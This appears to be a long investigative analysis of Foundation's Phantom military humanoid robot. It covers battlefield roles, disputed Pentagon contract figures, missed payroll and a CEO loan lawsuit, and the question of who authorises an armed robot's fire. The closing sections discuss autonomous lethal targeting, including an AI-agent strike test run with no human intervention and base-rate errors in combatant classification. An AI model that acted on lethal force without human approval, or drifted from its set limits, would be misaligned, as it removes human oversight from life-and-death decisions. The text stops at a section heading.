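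Wheeled robots rarely reach their top speed near the front. In March 2026, a robot called the Bizon took 12 hours to fetch a casualty from 12 km away, averaging 2 km/h. At that speed, the wheeled robot would take as long to move the 200 kg as an MK-2 walking at full speed, but it would make one round trip across the dangerous ground instead of three. The MK-2 would also have to slow down on ground as bad as the Bizon crossed.

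A small drone can bring bandages or a radio battery, and a heavy one can fly larger loads over mud. Four-legged robots suit steep or wooded paths, but they typically carry far less than a wheeled vehicle. The Phantom is the least suitable option for delivering supplies, unless the last few metres require climbing down a ladder.

Autonomy won't change that order, because self-driving software is easier to use on a vehicle that doesn't also have to keep its balance. In November a Ukrainian National Guard unit reported that its ground robot had covered almost 20 km with nobody steering, after the crew had scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D map (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). This left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones.

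Searching a two-storey house suits the Phantom much better. Wheeled and tracked robots are sharply limited in the obstacles they can cross, and robots still can't climb, jump or wade as well as infantry, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). A tracked robot may get up a clear, shallow staircase but not one covered in rubble. A small drone can get upstairs in seconds and search an open house faster than anything on the ground. But it can't open a bedroom door or move a mattress, and its battery lasts about half an hour.

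A humanoid could in theory do all of this, but the published door trials suggest that today it would fall or get stuck too often. Its closest rival is a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, which some companies already sell. This robot can climb stairs and open doors, and it stands lower and has four feet to balance on. The Phantom has a second hand and more reach, and it might eventually use a soldier's rifle, but it would be the better choice only in houses where those advantages matter.

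Humanoids are least suited to holding a position. The robot that held a position for 45 days could stay in place with its machine gun for 48 hours between services. A standing MK-2 would use eight to 12 batteries in that time. Sitting would save power, but the army would then be paying for legs it didn't use, and the gun would be less steady than on a mount.

Small drones can't hold ground either, because they have to land about every half hour, but they are good for observation. They watched over the 45-day robot and found targets for its operator. Dmytro, a soldier from the brigade that used the robot, still told CEPA that robots alone cannot win a modern war, because the enemy will move in wherever there is no infantry.

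### Two hundred doors

The human shape could therefore be an advantage in searching buildings that nobody has prepared, and perhaps in unloading crates and lifting casualties at the end of a wheeled robot's route. Neither of the two recent army robot contests compared a humanoid with other robots at these jobs.

The US Army's xTechHumanoid competition was for humanoid technology only. Nine finalists demonstrated their work at the Marine Corps base at Quantico in September 2026, and five won, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (2026). Foundation was not among the winners, though it may not have entered. The Army had offered prizes for up to two complete humanoids, according to the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, but only one winner appears to have brought one, a robot called Alex. The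 others won for parts such as power sources and touch sensors for fingers, and the Army still wants more research on power and endurance. Alex came from the Florida institute where Robert Griffin works. His doubts about robot soldiers are more persuasive because his institute is developing a humanoid that the Army might buy, although this also makes the institute a competitor of Foundation.

Ukraine's Wild UGV tournament in November brought together 20 military units and included the country's first contest in evacuating the wounded with ground robots, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Hosts First Competition on Evacuating the Wounded Using UGVs* (2026). A similar contest, run by soldiers instead of manufacturers, would be a good place to test the Phantom fairly.

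The test could use 20 two-storey houses with about ten doors each. The organisers would lock some doors, put rubble on the stairs, hide volunteers in some rooms and occasionally jam the radio link. Soldiers with equal training would search every house three times, once with a Phantom, once with a four-legged robot with an arm, and once with a tracked robot paired with a small drone. They would search the houses in a different order with each machine, and the organisers would move the volunteers and lock different doors between runs. Independent judges would record how many houses each machine searched completely, how long it took, how many volunteers it missed, and how often a person had to go in and rescue it.

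Suppose an army has 100 houses to search. The tracked robot and drone can fully search 50 of them, the Phantom can search 90, and the army loses ten ground robots whichever type it uses. Ten tracked robots at $30,000 each cost $300,000, and ten Phantoms at $100,000 each cost $1 million. The extra $700,000 would spare soldiers from entering 40 houses, at $17,500 per house. A rich army would very likely pay that, so the Phantom's price matters less in this job than whether it can get through the doors. But if a four-legged robot at $30,000 could search 85 houses with the same losses, the Phantom would spare soldiers only five more entries, at $140,000 each.

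Testing each machine in 20 houses would usually be enough to tell a 90% success rate from a 50% one, but telling 90% from 85% would take nearly 700 houses per machine.

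## Contracts, production targets and finances

By November 2026, Foundation couldn't pay its staff. It had seemed well funded that spring, when Fox Business reported its $24 million Pentagon contract and the company planned to build thousands of robots before the end of the year.

### Who holds the $24 million

On 23 April Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business told viewers that Foundation had "just secured a $24 million contract with the Pentagon". Semafor also described a single, recently signed deal. But when WIRED asked for details, Foundation described five contracts. It had inherited two from Boardwalk Robotics, which it bought in 2024, and the other three came through the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit laboratory that worked closely with Boardwalk. WIRED concluded that Foundation didn't appear to have won any new government money on its own.

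Focal News found no $24 million award to Foundation in federal spending records. Boardwalk, now a Foundation subsidiary, held four contracts worth $3.22 million in total, two more than Foundation described to WIRED, perhaps because Foundation left out finished work. One Boardwalk project, listed in inknowvation's *SupplyBot*, ended in October 2021. The Army paid $111,359 for research on a humanoid that could resupply soldiers where ordinary ground vehicles can't go. Boardwalk was therefore working on the Phantom's main military job years before Foundation existed.

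The only known award close to $24 million went to IHMC. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an August 2025 contract under which the Office of Naval Research could pay the institute up to $24,817,299. The contract is for "Squadbot V3", a humanoid for outdoor use in cities.

By around November 2025, a quarter of the way through the one-year contract, the Navy had obligated, or legally committed, about $1.3 million. That was 5% of the contract's ceiling, which is the most the government can pay. The Navy may have added more since. The contract was due to end on 20 August 2026, so it won't fund anything in 2027 unless the Navy extended it.

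The Navy pays IHMC, so Foundation could receive money only from IHMC, for doing part of the work. HigherGov lists no subcontracts, but contractors sometimes report them late, so Foundation or Boardwalk may have received a share of the $24.8 million. They could not have received all of it unless IHMC did none of the work.

| Sum | What it is | Who holds the contract |
|---|---|---|
| $24.8 million | Ceiling for Squadbot V3 (HigherGov) | IHMC |
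| $1.3 million | Obligated for Squadbot V3 by late 2025 (HigherGov) | IHMC |
| $3.22 million | Four contracts together (Focal News) | Boardwalk |
| About $1.8 million | Air Force research award, probably one of the four (The Next Web) | Boardwalk |
| $111,359 | Army study of a resupply robot, 2020–21 (inknowvation) | Boardwalk |

Foundation's wording was looser than Bartiromo's. The company said it had secured about $24 million in Pentagon research work related to humanoid robots, according to Particle.news' *Eric Trump Touts $24 Million Pentagon Robotics Deal on Fox*. That claim is easier to defend because IHMC's project is research on humanoids, but most people would take "secured" to mean that the money was going to Foundation.

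It is still unclear how Foundation arrived at $24 million. According to Particle.news, TIME reported that the total came from Army, Navy and Air Force contracts. But IHMC's Navy contract alone has a ceiling of more than $24 million, before any Army or Air Force contracts are added. Foundation may have counted only its expected share of IHMC's work, or the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence.

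Earlier reports gave inconsistent totals. In February, eWeek reported at least $18 million in military contracts, based on federal data reviewed by NBC Bay Area. A month later, de Boer's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots* gave $10 million. The reported total fell by $8 million and then rose by $14 million within about two months, though WIRED found no sign of new awards. Different ways of counting probably explain most of the change.

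Boardwalk's four contracts and the money obligated to IHMC by late 2025 total about $4.5 million, less than a fifth of the $24 million cited on television. Some of the $4.5 million was for work Boardwalk finished before Foundation bought it. Wilkins attributes the $24 million contract to the purchase of Boardwalk, but the Navy signed the Squadbot contract about a year later, so Foundation can't have inherited it that way.

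### What a Phase III award is

Foundation also says it has a "Phase III" designation under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which sets aside part of the federal research budget for small companies. Phase I pays a company to find out whether an idea could work, and Phase II usually pays for a prototype. Phase III covers later work that builds on the earlier research, with money from outside the programme.

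The main advantage of Phase III is that an agency can give the company a contract without another competition. The right to such contracts can pass to a new owner, which is probably how Foundation, founded in 2024, acquired it. If the Army wanted 50 humanoids to carry supplies, for example, it could negotiate directly with Foundation instead of inviting bids from its rivals, provided the robots grew out of Boardwalk's SupplyBot research.

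The designation does not require any agency to buy from Foundation, and new work under it must follow from the earlier work. TIME described it as a sign that Foundation is a pre-approved supplier, according to Particle.news, which makes it sound closer to a sale than it is. A contract to arm the Phantom would be harder to connect to SupplyBot than one for carrying water, though Boardwalk's other research may offer a better link.

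Even a signed Phase III contract can commit very little money at first. Defense Daily lists one for Firestorm Labs, a San Diego company, with a ceiling of $100 million, of which the Air Force obligated $5,000 at the time of the award.

### Eric Trump and the corruption charge

Eric Trump is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. Pathak told WIRED that Trump is "an engineer at heart" who does milling at home. Trump's most visible work for the company has been publicity. On Fox Business, he praised robots that "fist-bump you" and follow commands, and said the United States had to win a robotics race with China.

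Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement "corruption in plain sight", and a national security lawyer urged Trump to preserve his records, according to Particle.news' *Eric Trump promotes $24 million Pentagon robotics work on Fox*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a critic who called the US government one of the most corrupt on earth. The White House press secretary has said that investments by Eric Trump and his brother Donald Trump Jr. don't create conflicts of interest.

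Foundation doesn't seem to have answered Warren directly, but its best defence is in the list of contracts it gave WIRED. Boardwalk began the SupplyBot study in 2020, before Foundation existed. IHMC won the Squadbot contract in an open competition that drew 99 bids, though most were probably not for humanoids, because the Navy had invited research ideas on many subjects. If the Pentagon never gave Foundation a new $24 million contract, Eric Trump can't have helped it get one. Foundation didn't correct the television version, which made the company look more successful and more corrupt than the records suggest.

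The concern about future contracts is stronger. Pathak told Fox News in April that Foundation was talking to "almost all national security government bodies", including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Department of Homeland Security, according to Wilkins. An official choosing between Foundation and a competitor would know that the president's son could profit from the decision, and this could influence the choice even if nobody asked for a favour. The Phase III designation adds to the problem because it could let the official award the contract without competing bids, leaving outsiders with no rival offer to compare it with.

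None of this is evidence that an official has favoured Foundation. Warren's charge concerns the appearance of favouritism and the opportunity for it, and both exist no matter how little money has changed hands so far.

### The lease and the $20,000 robot

Foundation leases the MK-1 for about $100,000 a year, according to Robotics Press' *$24M for a Humanoid Robot With No Public Reliability Data*. Politis gave that figure as the purchase price, and may have confused the two. At the leasing rate, three years' use would cost about $300,000.

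The lease's value to a factory depends on how many hours the robot works. At 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time worker's hours, the $100,000 annual lease comes to $50 an hour. If the robot could work day and night all year, the cost would fall to about $11 an hour. Foundation would need a robot that rarely broke down to get near the lower figure, and someone would have to pay for charging and repairs.

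Foundation hopes each robot will cost less than $20,000 in the long term, according to the BBC report carried by Hiru News, though that isn't necessarily the price a customer would pay. Some of the company's actual costs have emerged in a lawsuit. In 2025 Foundation ordered $2.2 million of components from Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, as part of a plan to build 100 robots, according to Focal News. If the order covered all 100, Baro's parts alone cost $22,000 per robot.

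Pathak says the MK-2's simpler design has halved the cost of materials and parts, as InternetUA reported in November. If that applies to the kind of parts Baro made, they would now cost $11,000 per robot. Foundation would have $9,000 left for any other parts, assembly, testing and the factory. That might be possible in a plant making tens of thousands of robots a year, but it is very unlikely for robots that staff build by hand.

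### From 50,000 robots to 5,000

In 2025 Pathak planned to build 50,000 Phantoms by the end of 2027, according to OODA Loop's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work* and eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*. A December blog post on ufobroadcast (2025) gave yearly figures of 40, 10,000 and 40,000 robots. The target has since become smaller and less specific.

| Date of statement | Target | Robots that outsiders had seen or reported |
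|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 10,000 in 2026 (NewsNation) | An MK-1 shown to reporters |
| December 2025 | 40 in 2025, 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027 (ufobroadcast) | Hand-built MK-1s |
| About June 2026 | "Thousands" in 2026 (eWeek) | MK-1s in San Francisco, and two that Foundation says it sent to Ukraine |
| June 2026 | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 (Hiru News) | The same, with an MK-2 under construction |
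| November 2026 | Early MK-2 production from early 2027, with no number (InternetUA) | The MK-2 in company films |
| Reported in December 2026 | 5,000 in 2027, after a move to a larger site (Focal News) | No mass production |

Outsiders have described only a handful of Foundation's robots. The company may have built more, since it has customers in industry, and it may even have reached its 2025 target of 40. But going from 40 robots to 10,000 in a year would have meant a 250-fold increase. The plan for 2027 would have required finishing a robot every 13 minutes, day and night. That is more than half the current rate of the entire industry, which shipped about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026.

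Pathak acknowledged that this was an enormous undertaking and pointed to his team. His head of manufacturing, a former Tesla director, had worked on increasing production of the Model X and Model Y. That experience is relevant, but Tesla already had a car factory when it began making those models, whereas Foundation had a workshop.

The June target was also lower than it looks, because reaching a pace of 40,000 robots a year by December 2027 is much easier than building 40,000 during the year. If production rose steadily from zero in January to that pace, the factory would make only 20,000 robots in 2027.

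Money was probably the tightest limit. At Baro's figure of $22,000 per robot, components for 10,000 Phantoms would have cost $220 million. Sacra puts Foundation's early funding at a total of about $21 million. According to The Next Web, the company was trying to raise $500 million at a valuation of more than $3 billion. Without that money, it could not carry out its plan for 2026. Wilkins calls Foundation a $3.4 billion company, but that is the valuation it hopes for, and it means little until somebody invests at that price.

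Foundation's latest target is 5,000 robots in 2027, an eighth of its earlier target for that year. Even if each robot cost only $20,000 to build, Foundation would need $100 million, and it would have to pay for most of the parts before customers paid it.

### The missed paydays

The company had been slow to pay some people well before it ran out of cash. In December 2025 it dismissed Brandon Shrewsbury, its chief robotics engineer, six weeks before his first stock options would have vested. Two months later Jack Doan, then head of people, texted him to apologise for a delayed payment and said Pathak had not yet approved the request. In July 2026 Shrewsbury asked a San Francisco court to send his claim to arbitration. He says Foundation owes him $100,000 in severance and expenses.

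The first known payroll shortfall came in August 2026. Employees were paid about two days late, after an existing investor provided a bridge loan (short-term funding until the company could raise more), according to Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). That month, Baro Studio sued for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs, more than half the value of its order. A judge has since ruled, apparently in Baro's favour.

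Foundation paid its staff on 15 October but missed the 30 October payroll. Staff were still waiting for that pay when CNBC broke the story on 14 November. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal* (2026) reported the missed payroll alongside the contract that Eric Trump had promoted in April. Foundation presented the MK-2 on 18 November.

*Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company told employees on the evening of Friday 20 November that their health insurance had ended as of October, so anyone who had seen a doctor since then could face an unexpected bill. Foundation offered cover for November through COBRA, a US law that lets people stay on an employer's plan if they pay the full premium. It promised to reimburse employees and said it was signing up with a new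 provider. But a family's premium can exceed $2,000 a month, and these employees hadn't been paid for five weeks.

Foundation blamed the loss of cover on Rippling, the firm that ran its benefits, and said it had last run payroll through Rippling in October. Rippling disagreed, and referred CNBC to the situation of clients that can't meet their payroll and benefits obligations. By both accounts, staff lost their cover around the time Foundation stopped paying them.

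Foundation later paid a month of back wages, then missed the November payroll for most workers, according to Faisal. On 30 November it dismissed the four employees in Los Angeles who had reported to LeBlanc. Pathak said he was moving their work to the San Francisco headquarters.

Missed wages could harm the Phantom's development as well as Foundation's employees. An engineer who understands the robot's joints or balance controller can find another job quickly, and a replacement would need months to learn the machine. Foundation had already lost at least two employees in 2025 over its turn towards weapons, according to a former employee, who told Focal News, "Nobody was comfortable with it."

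### The loan and LeBlanc's lawsuit

Pathak borrowed $4.6 million from Foundation to buy a house in Sausalito, California. Economy Media's summary of CNBC's first report dates the loan to 2024, but August 2025 is better supported. Court documents give that date, and Faisal's summary of CNBC's December report also gives 2025.

In 2024, the $4.6 million loan would have used up more than 40% of the $11 million Foundation had announced. By August 2025, the company may have had more money, but the loan would still have been more than a fifth of Sacra's $21 million total.

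Pathak was the only board member when he authorised the loan, so there were no other directors to vote on it. He also owned most of the shares, so nobody inside the company could stop him. LeBlanc wanted Pathak to repay the money to ease the cash shortage and asked Foundation's lawyer for the loan documents. Pathak fired LeBlanc on 25 November.

LeBlanc alleges that Pathak dismissed him in retaliation for raising concerns about the loan and the missed payroll. His termination letter accused him of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but named no specific incident, according to Business Insider's account of the complaint, which Faisal relays. LeBlanc denies the accusations. In its December statement, Foundation Future Industries said it had dismissed him for cause after an internal investigation into "documented conduct", which it did not describe.

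LeBlanc sued Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court on 2 December. His claims include wrongful termination, whistleblower retaliation, defamation and unpaid wages. He calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and alleges that Pathak hid the loan from investors while raising money. He also alleges that Foundation owes about $7 million to suppliers and other creditors. The case has not been decided.

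LeBlanc has a lot to gain from this account, since he says his dismissal put his shares at risk. As Foundation's president, he also helped run the company he now criticises. The evidence for the loan and the missed paydays doesn't depend on his word, because CNBC reported both before he sued, and Pathak has defended the loan rather than denied it. There is much less public evidence for the allegation that Pathak deceived investors. Testing it would require the documents Foundation showed investors, or testimony from them.

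Pathak has told staff that the loan is unrelated to the company's money troubles. He also says he has put his own money into Foundation and draws only a nominal salary. He may be right that the loan didn't cause the crisis, because Foundation had been trying since at least January to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, without success. But repaying it would have helped. If the company had 100 employees who each cost $12,500 a month, which is only a guess, $4.6 million would cover payroll for more than three and a half months. His own investment might offset the loan, depending on how much he put in and whether he has taken any of it out.

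The loan also makes it harder to raise money, because a new investor would be buying into a company whose chief executive owes it millions and has had the power to decide when to pay. Pathak is now seeking another bridge loan and, according to Faisal, hopes that Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate connected to the Trump family, will invest $150 million. That is more than 20 times the debts LeBlanc alleges, and could pay for 5,000 robots at $20,000 each. It would also raise the question about Eric Trump in a new form, because a foreign company with links to his family would be rescuing a business in which he owns a stake.

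### Synapse

Pathak's previous company, Synapse, ended in a dispute about missing money. When it collapsed in 2024, more than 100,000 people lost access to $265 million held at its partner banks. The banks held customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse kept the records of who owned what. Those records didn't match the cash in the banks, so nobody could be sure how much to give each customer.

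Customers couldn't access $265 million, of which an estimated $85 million seemed to be missing altogether. The banks could account for the rest, roughly two-thirds of the total.

Investors, suppliers and the Pentagon have good reason to look closely at how Foundation keeps its accounts, although Synapse's collapse doesn't prove anything about the house loan. Synapse's customers lost access to their own savings, while Foundation lent company money to its majority owner. Foundation's early fundraising is another reason for scrutiny, since it advertised a $300 million General Motors order to investors in 2024 and General Motors denied it.

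### The new directors

Foundation began to address some of these problems on 7 December, when it announced that two directors had joined its board. Dmitriy Chebotarev runs Vosht Capital, the company's largest investor. Richie Mathews, a technology executive, will oversee finance and look for a permanent chief financial officer. Arjun Sethi has left, so Pathak is the only remaining founder.

Two new directors could outvote Pathak on a matter such as a loan, but as majority owner he can probably replace them. Both expressed full confidence in him when they joined, and Mathews said the board still needed to add independent directors. Chebotarev, however, has a strong reason to watch the company's spending, because his firm has the most to lose of any outside investor.

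The company also appointed defence advisers, including Brian Hibbeln, the first director of the Pentagon's Special Capabilities Office, where he oversaw more than $2 billion in resources. He could help Foundation find a military customer and understand its needs, but the company would still need money from elsewhere to build the robots in the meantime.

Pathak called the previous six months "the hardest a company can face" and said Foundation's mission was to build the best heavy industrial robots in the world. The statement mentions defence several times but never arming the Phantom. Mathews still had to finish the financial plan for 2027, the year Foundation had said it would begin testing weapons.

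## Who decides when an armed robot fires

If Foundation finds the money to test an armed Phantom, it will also have to settle who decides when the robot fires. Its stated policy in November 2025 was that a person always does, and it repeated that intention in a TIME article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted. Pathak loosened the policy in June 2026. According to Hiru News, he told the BBC that people should approve any lethal force before the robot can use it, except where firing without approval might avert a catastrophe, and that he could imagine situations in which approval mattered less. The next month he gave Duncan the example of a robot with less than a minute to act.

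These positions contradict each other if the policy covers every shot. They are compatible if the policy is a default with exceptions, or a rule for today's robots that Pathak expects to relax later. Either way, the promise is weaker than it sounds, because the exception could cover most of a Phantom's fighting. When a robot opens a door and finds someone holding a rifle, the encounter is over in seconds. People would still approve slower shots, such as one at a sniper the army has been watching all morning.

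An operator who is already watching the video can approve or refuse a shot in a few seconds, so the minute runs out only when the link is bad or the operator is busy with other robots. Suppose one operator supervises 20 Phantoms and needs 15 seconds to switch to a robot's camera, understand the scene and answer. If five robots send requests at once, the last one waits 75 seconds. With an operator for each robot, none of them would wait, so time runs short partly because there are too few operators.

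Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation* reports that Pathak doubts remote control alone can run large fleets, which gives Foundation a commercial reason to want fewer operators. The Next Web sees a tension between the company's policy on force and its ambition to "reduce teleoperation needs over time". The two can coexist, since a robot can walk, balance and open doors by itself and still wait for a person before it shoots. But Pathak's plan for a person to step in after the software makes a mistake doesn't carry over to weapons, because a person can move a crate off the wrong shelf but can't undo a shot.

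American policy wouldn't hold Foundation to its promise either. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although The Next Web reports that it does. An army that bought Phantoms with an approval step could remove it by changing the software, and would have reasons to do so in a war. AI-guided drones in Ukraine already attack without a person's approval when jamming cuts the link to their pilots. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the appeal of taking humans out of the loop is "extremely high" and that neither side in a war can see what the other is doing.

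### A man behind a bedroom door

In a hypothetical case, an armed Phantom is searching a house for a fighter. It opens a bedroom door, and its cameras show a man four metres away with something long in his hand. The engagement has five steps: detecting the man, identifying him and the object, deciding whether to shoot, firing, and stopping. In this example, video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and a command takes another quarter of a second to get back.

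Under direct control, the operator identifies the target, aims and fires. She sees the man a quarter of a second late and takes perhaps two seconds to recognise a rifle and aim, so the shot comes about two and a half seconds after the door opens. If the man was waiting with a rifle, he has probably fired by then, and the army may have lost a robot. But the delay may also save the life of a man holding a broom, because it gives the operator time to see that he is unarmed.

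With a human in the loop, the software finds the man, labels the object, points the gun and prompts the operator for a yes or no. That might take her one second instead of two, mostly because she doesn't have to aim. But the word "rifle" on her screen may influence her before she has looked properly.

With a human on the loop, the software might fire two seconds after alerting the operator unless she vetoes the shot. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach her and her veto takes another quarter of a second to get back, she has a second and a half to look, think and press the button. If the delay grows to one second each way, she has no time.

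Under full autonomy, the human decision is made when a commander chooses the house and describes the target, and nobody needs to watch after that. Scout AI, another American defence company, tested this arrangement in February 2026, according to TIME. Its staff told the software where an enemy vehicle had last been, and seven AI agents (programs that plan and act for themselves) directed machines on the ground and in the air to find and destroy it. No person intervened after the first instruction. The target in this test, a vehicle, was much easier than a man in a bedroom would be.

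| | Detect and identify | Decide | Fire | Stop | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Operator, on video | Operator | Operator | Operator | The robot can't fire |
| Human in the loop | Software, then operator checks | Operator | Software aims and fires after approval | Operator or software | No approval, so no new shot |
| Human on the loop | Software, with a supervisor watching | Software, unless the supervisor objects | Software | Supervisor or software | The robot may fire unsupervised |
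| Full autonomy | Software | Software, within limits a commander set | Software | Software | No change, and nobody can call the robot back |

If the man drops the rifle and raises his hands just as the gun starts firing, the operator has to see it and stop the gun. A rifle on automatic fires about ten rounds a second, so it would fire about five more during the half-second signal delay, and others while she reacted. Software on the robot could stop sooner, but only if it recognised the surrender. In late January 2026, three bloodied Russian soldiers surrendered to an armed Ukrainian ground robot, according to TIME. A fully autonomous Phantom would have to recognise a surrender like theirs, even if one of the soldiers could raise only one arm.

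A lost link matters most with a human on the loop, because the supervisor can no longer see what is happening or object. If the robot is designed to fire unless she objects, it becomes fully autonomous when the link drops. Engineers can prevent this by having the robot hold its fire whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from her, but jamming would then stop it from firing.

Radio travels badly through earth and concrete, so an army sending robots into tunnels would have to connect them by cable, set up a chain of relays, or let them act alone. Even Chen (2026) reports in *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* that a company backed by Eric Trump said in November it was in talks to supply up to 1,000 humanoids for operations in Hamas tunnels. Israel had not confirmed the talks, and there was no signed contract. Hamas has also held hostages in its tunnels, so a robot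 would have to tell a hostage from a guard in the dark.

### Robots that can afford to wait

Pathak argues that armed humanoids would spare civilians because a machine on the ground can be more precise than one striking from the air. He is plainly right when the alternative is a bomb, because a bomb that kills a fighter may well kill the family in the next room, which a well-aimed bullet usually won't do.

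But a Phantom wouldn't always replace a bomb. If it replaces infantry, it has to do better than soldiers, who can tell that a child running at them with open scissors is hardly a threat. TIME, which gives this example, questions whether AI would judge the child the same way. If commanders use robots for raids they would otherwise have called off, any civilian deaths in those raids are additional.

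The robot's main advantage over a soldier is that the army can replace it. A soldier who hesitates at the bedroom door may die, so he has good reason to shoot a man holding a long object. A Phantom could wait until the man fired. Suppose soldiers meet such a man in each of 100 rooms, and ten of the men have rifles and 90 have brooms or crutches. If the soldiers mistakenly shoot a tenth of the harmless men, they shoot nine civilians. Robots that never fired first would shoot none of them, as long as they returned fire accurately. If every armed man destroyed a robot, the army would lose ten robots. At $100,000 each, that comes to $1 million, or about $111,000 for each civilian spared.

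This is the best argument for an armed humanoid, but it weakens Pathak's argument for autonomous fire. A robot that can risk waiting rarely has to act within a minute, unless it is protecting somebody else, such as a hostage or a soldier standing beside it. A remotely controlled robot can wait just as well, so the benefit depends on the robot's orders rather than its autonomy. Pathak's phrase for the first robot through a door, "first body and deadly", suggests that he imagines it waiting less before it fires.

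LeBlanc, who was still at Foundation when he spoke to TIME, added that robots don't feel fear or fatigue and don't commit war crimes under stress. Fear and exhaustion do lead soldiers to shoot the wrong people, but some atrocities happen because commanders order them. Soldiers sometimes refuse such orders, and a robot would refuse only if somebody had programmed it to.

A humanoid can also hurt people without firing, for example by falling on them. The MK-1 weighs 80 kg and is prone to falling. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, told TIME that a person who falls over next to a baby knows how to avoid landing on it, and wondered whether a humanoid would.

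### Nineteen fighters and 49 civilians

Patience helps when the robot faces one man in a doorway. If it has to pick fighters out of a population, even a small error rate can be disastrous. Take a neighbourhood of 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, and software that labels each person and is right about 95% of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. The share of flagged people who are really combatants is

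19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

If a robot shot everyone the software flagged, it would kill more than two civilians for every combatant, even though its maker could truthfully advertise the software as 95% accurate.

The result is so bad because civilians outnumber combatants 49 to 1, so misjudging even a small percentage of them means flagging a lot of people. For civilians to make up one in 20 of the people flagged, the software could misjudge only one of the 980. It would have to be right about civilians 99.9% of the time.

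The same software looks excellent at the front. If 950 of the 1,000 people there are combatants, it flags about 902 of them and two or three civilians, so 99.7% of its flags are correct. The front lines Foundation described to Semafor, which are away from civilians, are therefore a responsible place to start, but success there would be almost no evidence that a Phantom could choose targets safely in a town.

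The robot could reduce false alarms by walking closer and checking the 68 flagged people again. If the new errors had nothing to do with the old ones, about 18 combatants and two or three civilians would remain flagged. In practice the errors would overlap, because a crutch that looks like a rifle from four metres may still look like one from two. Good intelligence also helps. If an army already knows that half the people in a building are fighters, 95% of the software's flags there will be correct. But the intelligence could be out of date, and the fighters could already have left.

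The 95% is an assumption, since Foundation hasn't published how accurately Cortex tells combatants from civilians. The true rate would also depend on how people behave around the robot. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, told the BBC that the human shape is "extra worrying" because people will get used to friendly humanoids in civilian life and may misread a dangerous one. A child who has shaken hands with a robot in a shopping centre might run up to an armed Phantom, and the software might classify the running as an attack.

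### Missiles and people

Some weapons have fired automatically for decades. A warship's crew can set the Close-In Weapon System to automatic, and its radar then finds incoming missiles and directs the cannon without anyone approving each burst. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew has little time to decide whether to fire.

Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told Duncan that people who object to autonomous weapons often overlook the technology armies already use. He expects the US military to use more advanced autonomous weapons only after commanders have decided to use force and have legal clearance. The last human decision would then come earlier, but he said "human responsibility never goes away, at least according to Pentagon policy". For a Phantom, the decision that carries this responsibility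 would be to send the robot into the house, just as on a ship it is to switch the cannon to automatic.

Horowitz is right that a ban on all automatic fire would rule out weapons that protect sailors. But those weapons are a limited guide to what a robot should do in a bedroom. Radar can measure a missile's speed and heading, and hardly anything else flies at a ship that way. A fighter and a civilian can walk at the same speed and wear the same clothes, and the only visible difference may be what they do next. A missile also has nobody aboard and can't surrender. Holding fire is far more dangerous for a ship, which could lose its whole crew, than for a robot alone in a house.

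Automatic fire can hit friendly forces even at sea. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the cannon on the frigate USS Jarrett shot at chaff (metallic strips that confuse radar) that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Pathak's exception for urgent cases would be much easier to defend if he limited it to firing at objects. A Phantom that automatically shot down a small drone diving at the soldiers beside it would act in well under a minute, might save lives, and would work roughly like the ship's cannon. A stray bullet could still hit someone, but the software wouldn't have to decide whether to shoot a person.

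Ryan Gariepy, the Canadian engineer who founded Clearpath Robotics and led it into a campaign against autonomous weapons, is cautious for a simpler reason. He asks people whether they would let a robot manage all their email. "The technology is not ready yet," he told Duncan. "They fail in unexpected ways."

The email question will lose some of its force as AI improves, and some people would already let AI handle their routine messages, where they can apologise for a mistake. Gariepy's more lasting point is that the failures are unexpected. A commander can plan around a known error rate, for instance by keeping an armed robot out of towns, but not around a failure that nobody has seen yet. Griffin made a similar point to the BBC, saying that the human form gives an impression of human-level ability, while autonomous systems can't yet handle "open-ended uncertainty".

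A fleet could repeat such failures many times over, because robots with the same software, unlike soldiers, will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Foundation also wants to improve its software with data from working robots. TIME warns that an AI that keeps learning in the field may drift from its original limits. Each new version could fail in ways the old one didn't, so testers would have to repeat their tests.

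The best answer to Gariepy is that people fail unexpectedly too. Duncan reports that an American official told UN talks this year that human judgement in war is "often flawed, even when legally compliant". It is reasonable to expect a robot to do better than frightened 19-year-old soldiers rather than to be perfect, but somebody has to test whether it does by sending soldiers and robots through the same rooms, with actors playing civilians and no live ammunition. Until someone does, the claim that a Phantom would make fewer mistakes than soldiers is a guess.

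### Who answers for a wrong shot

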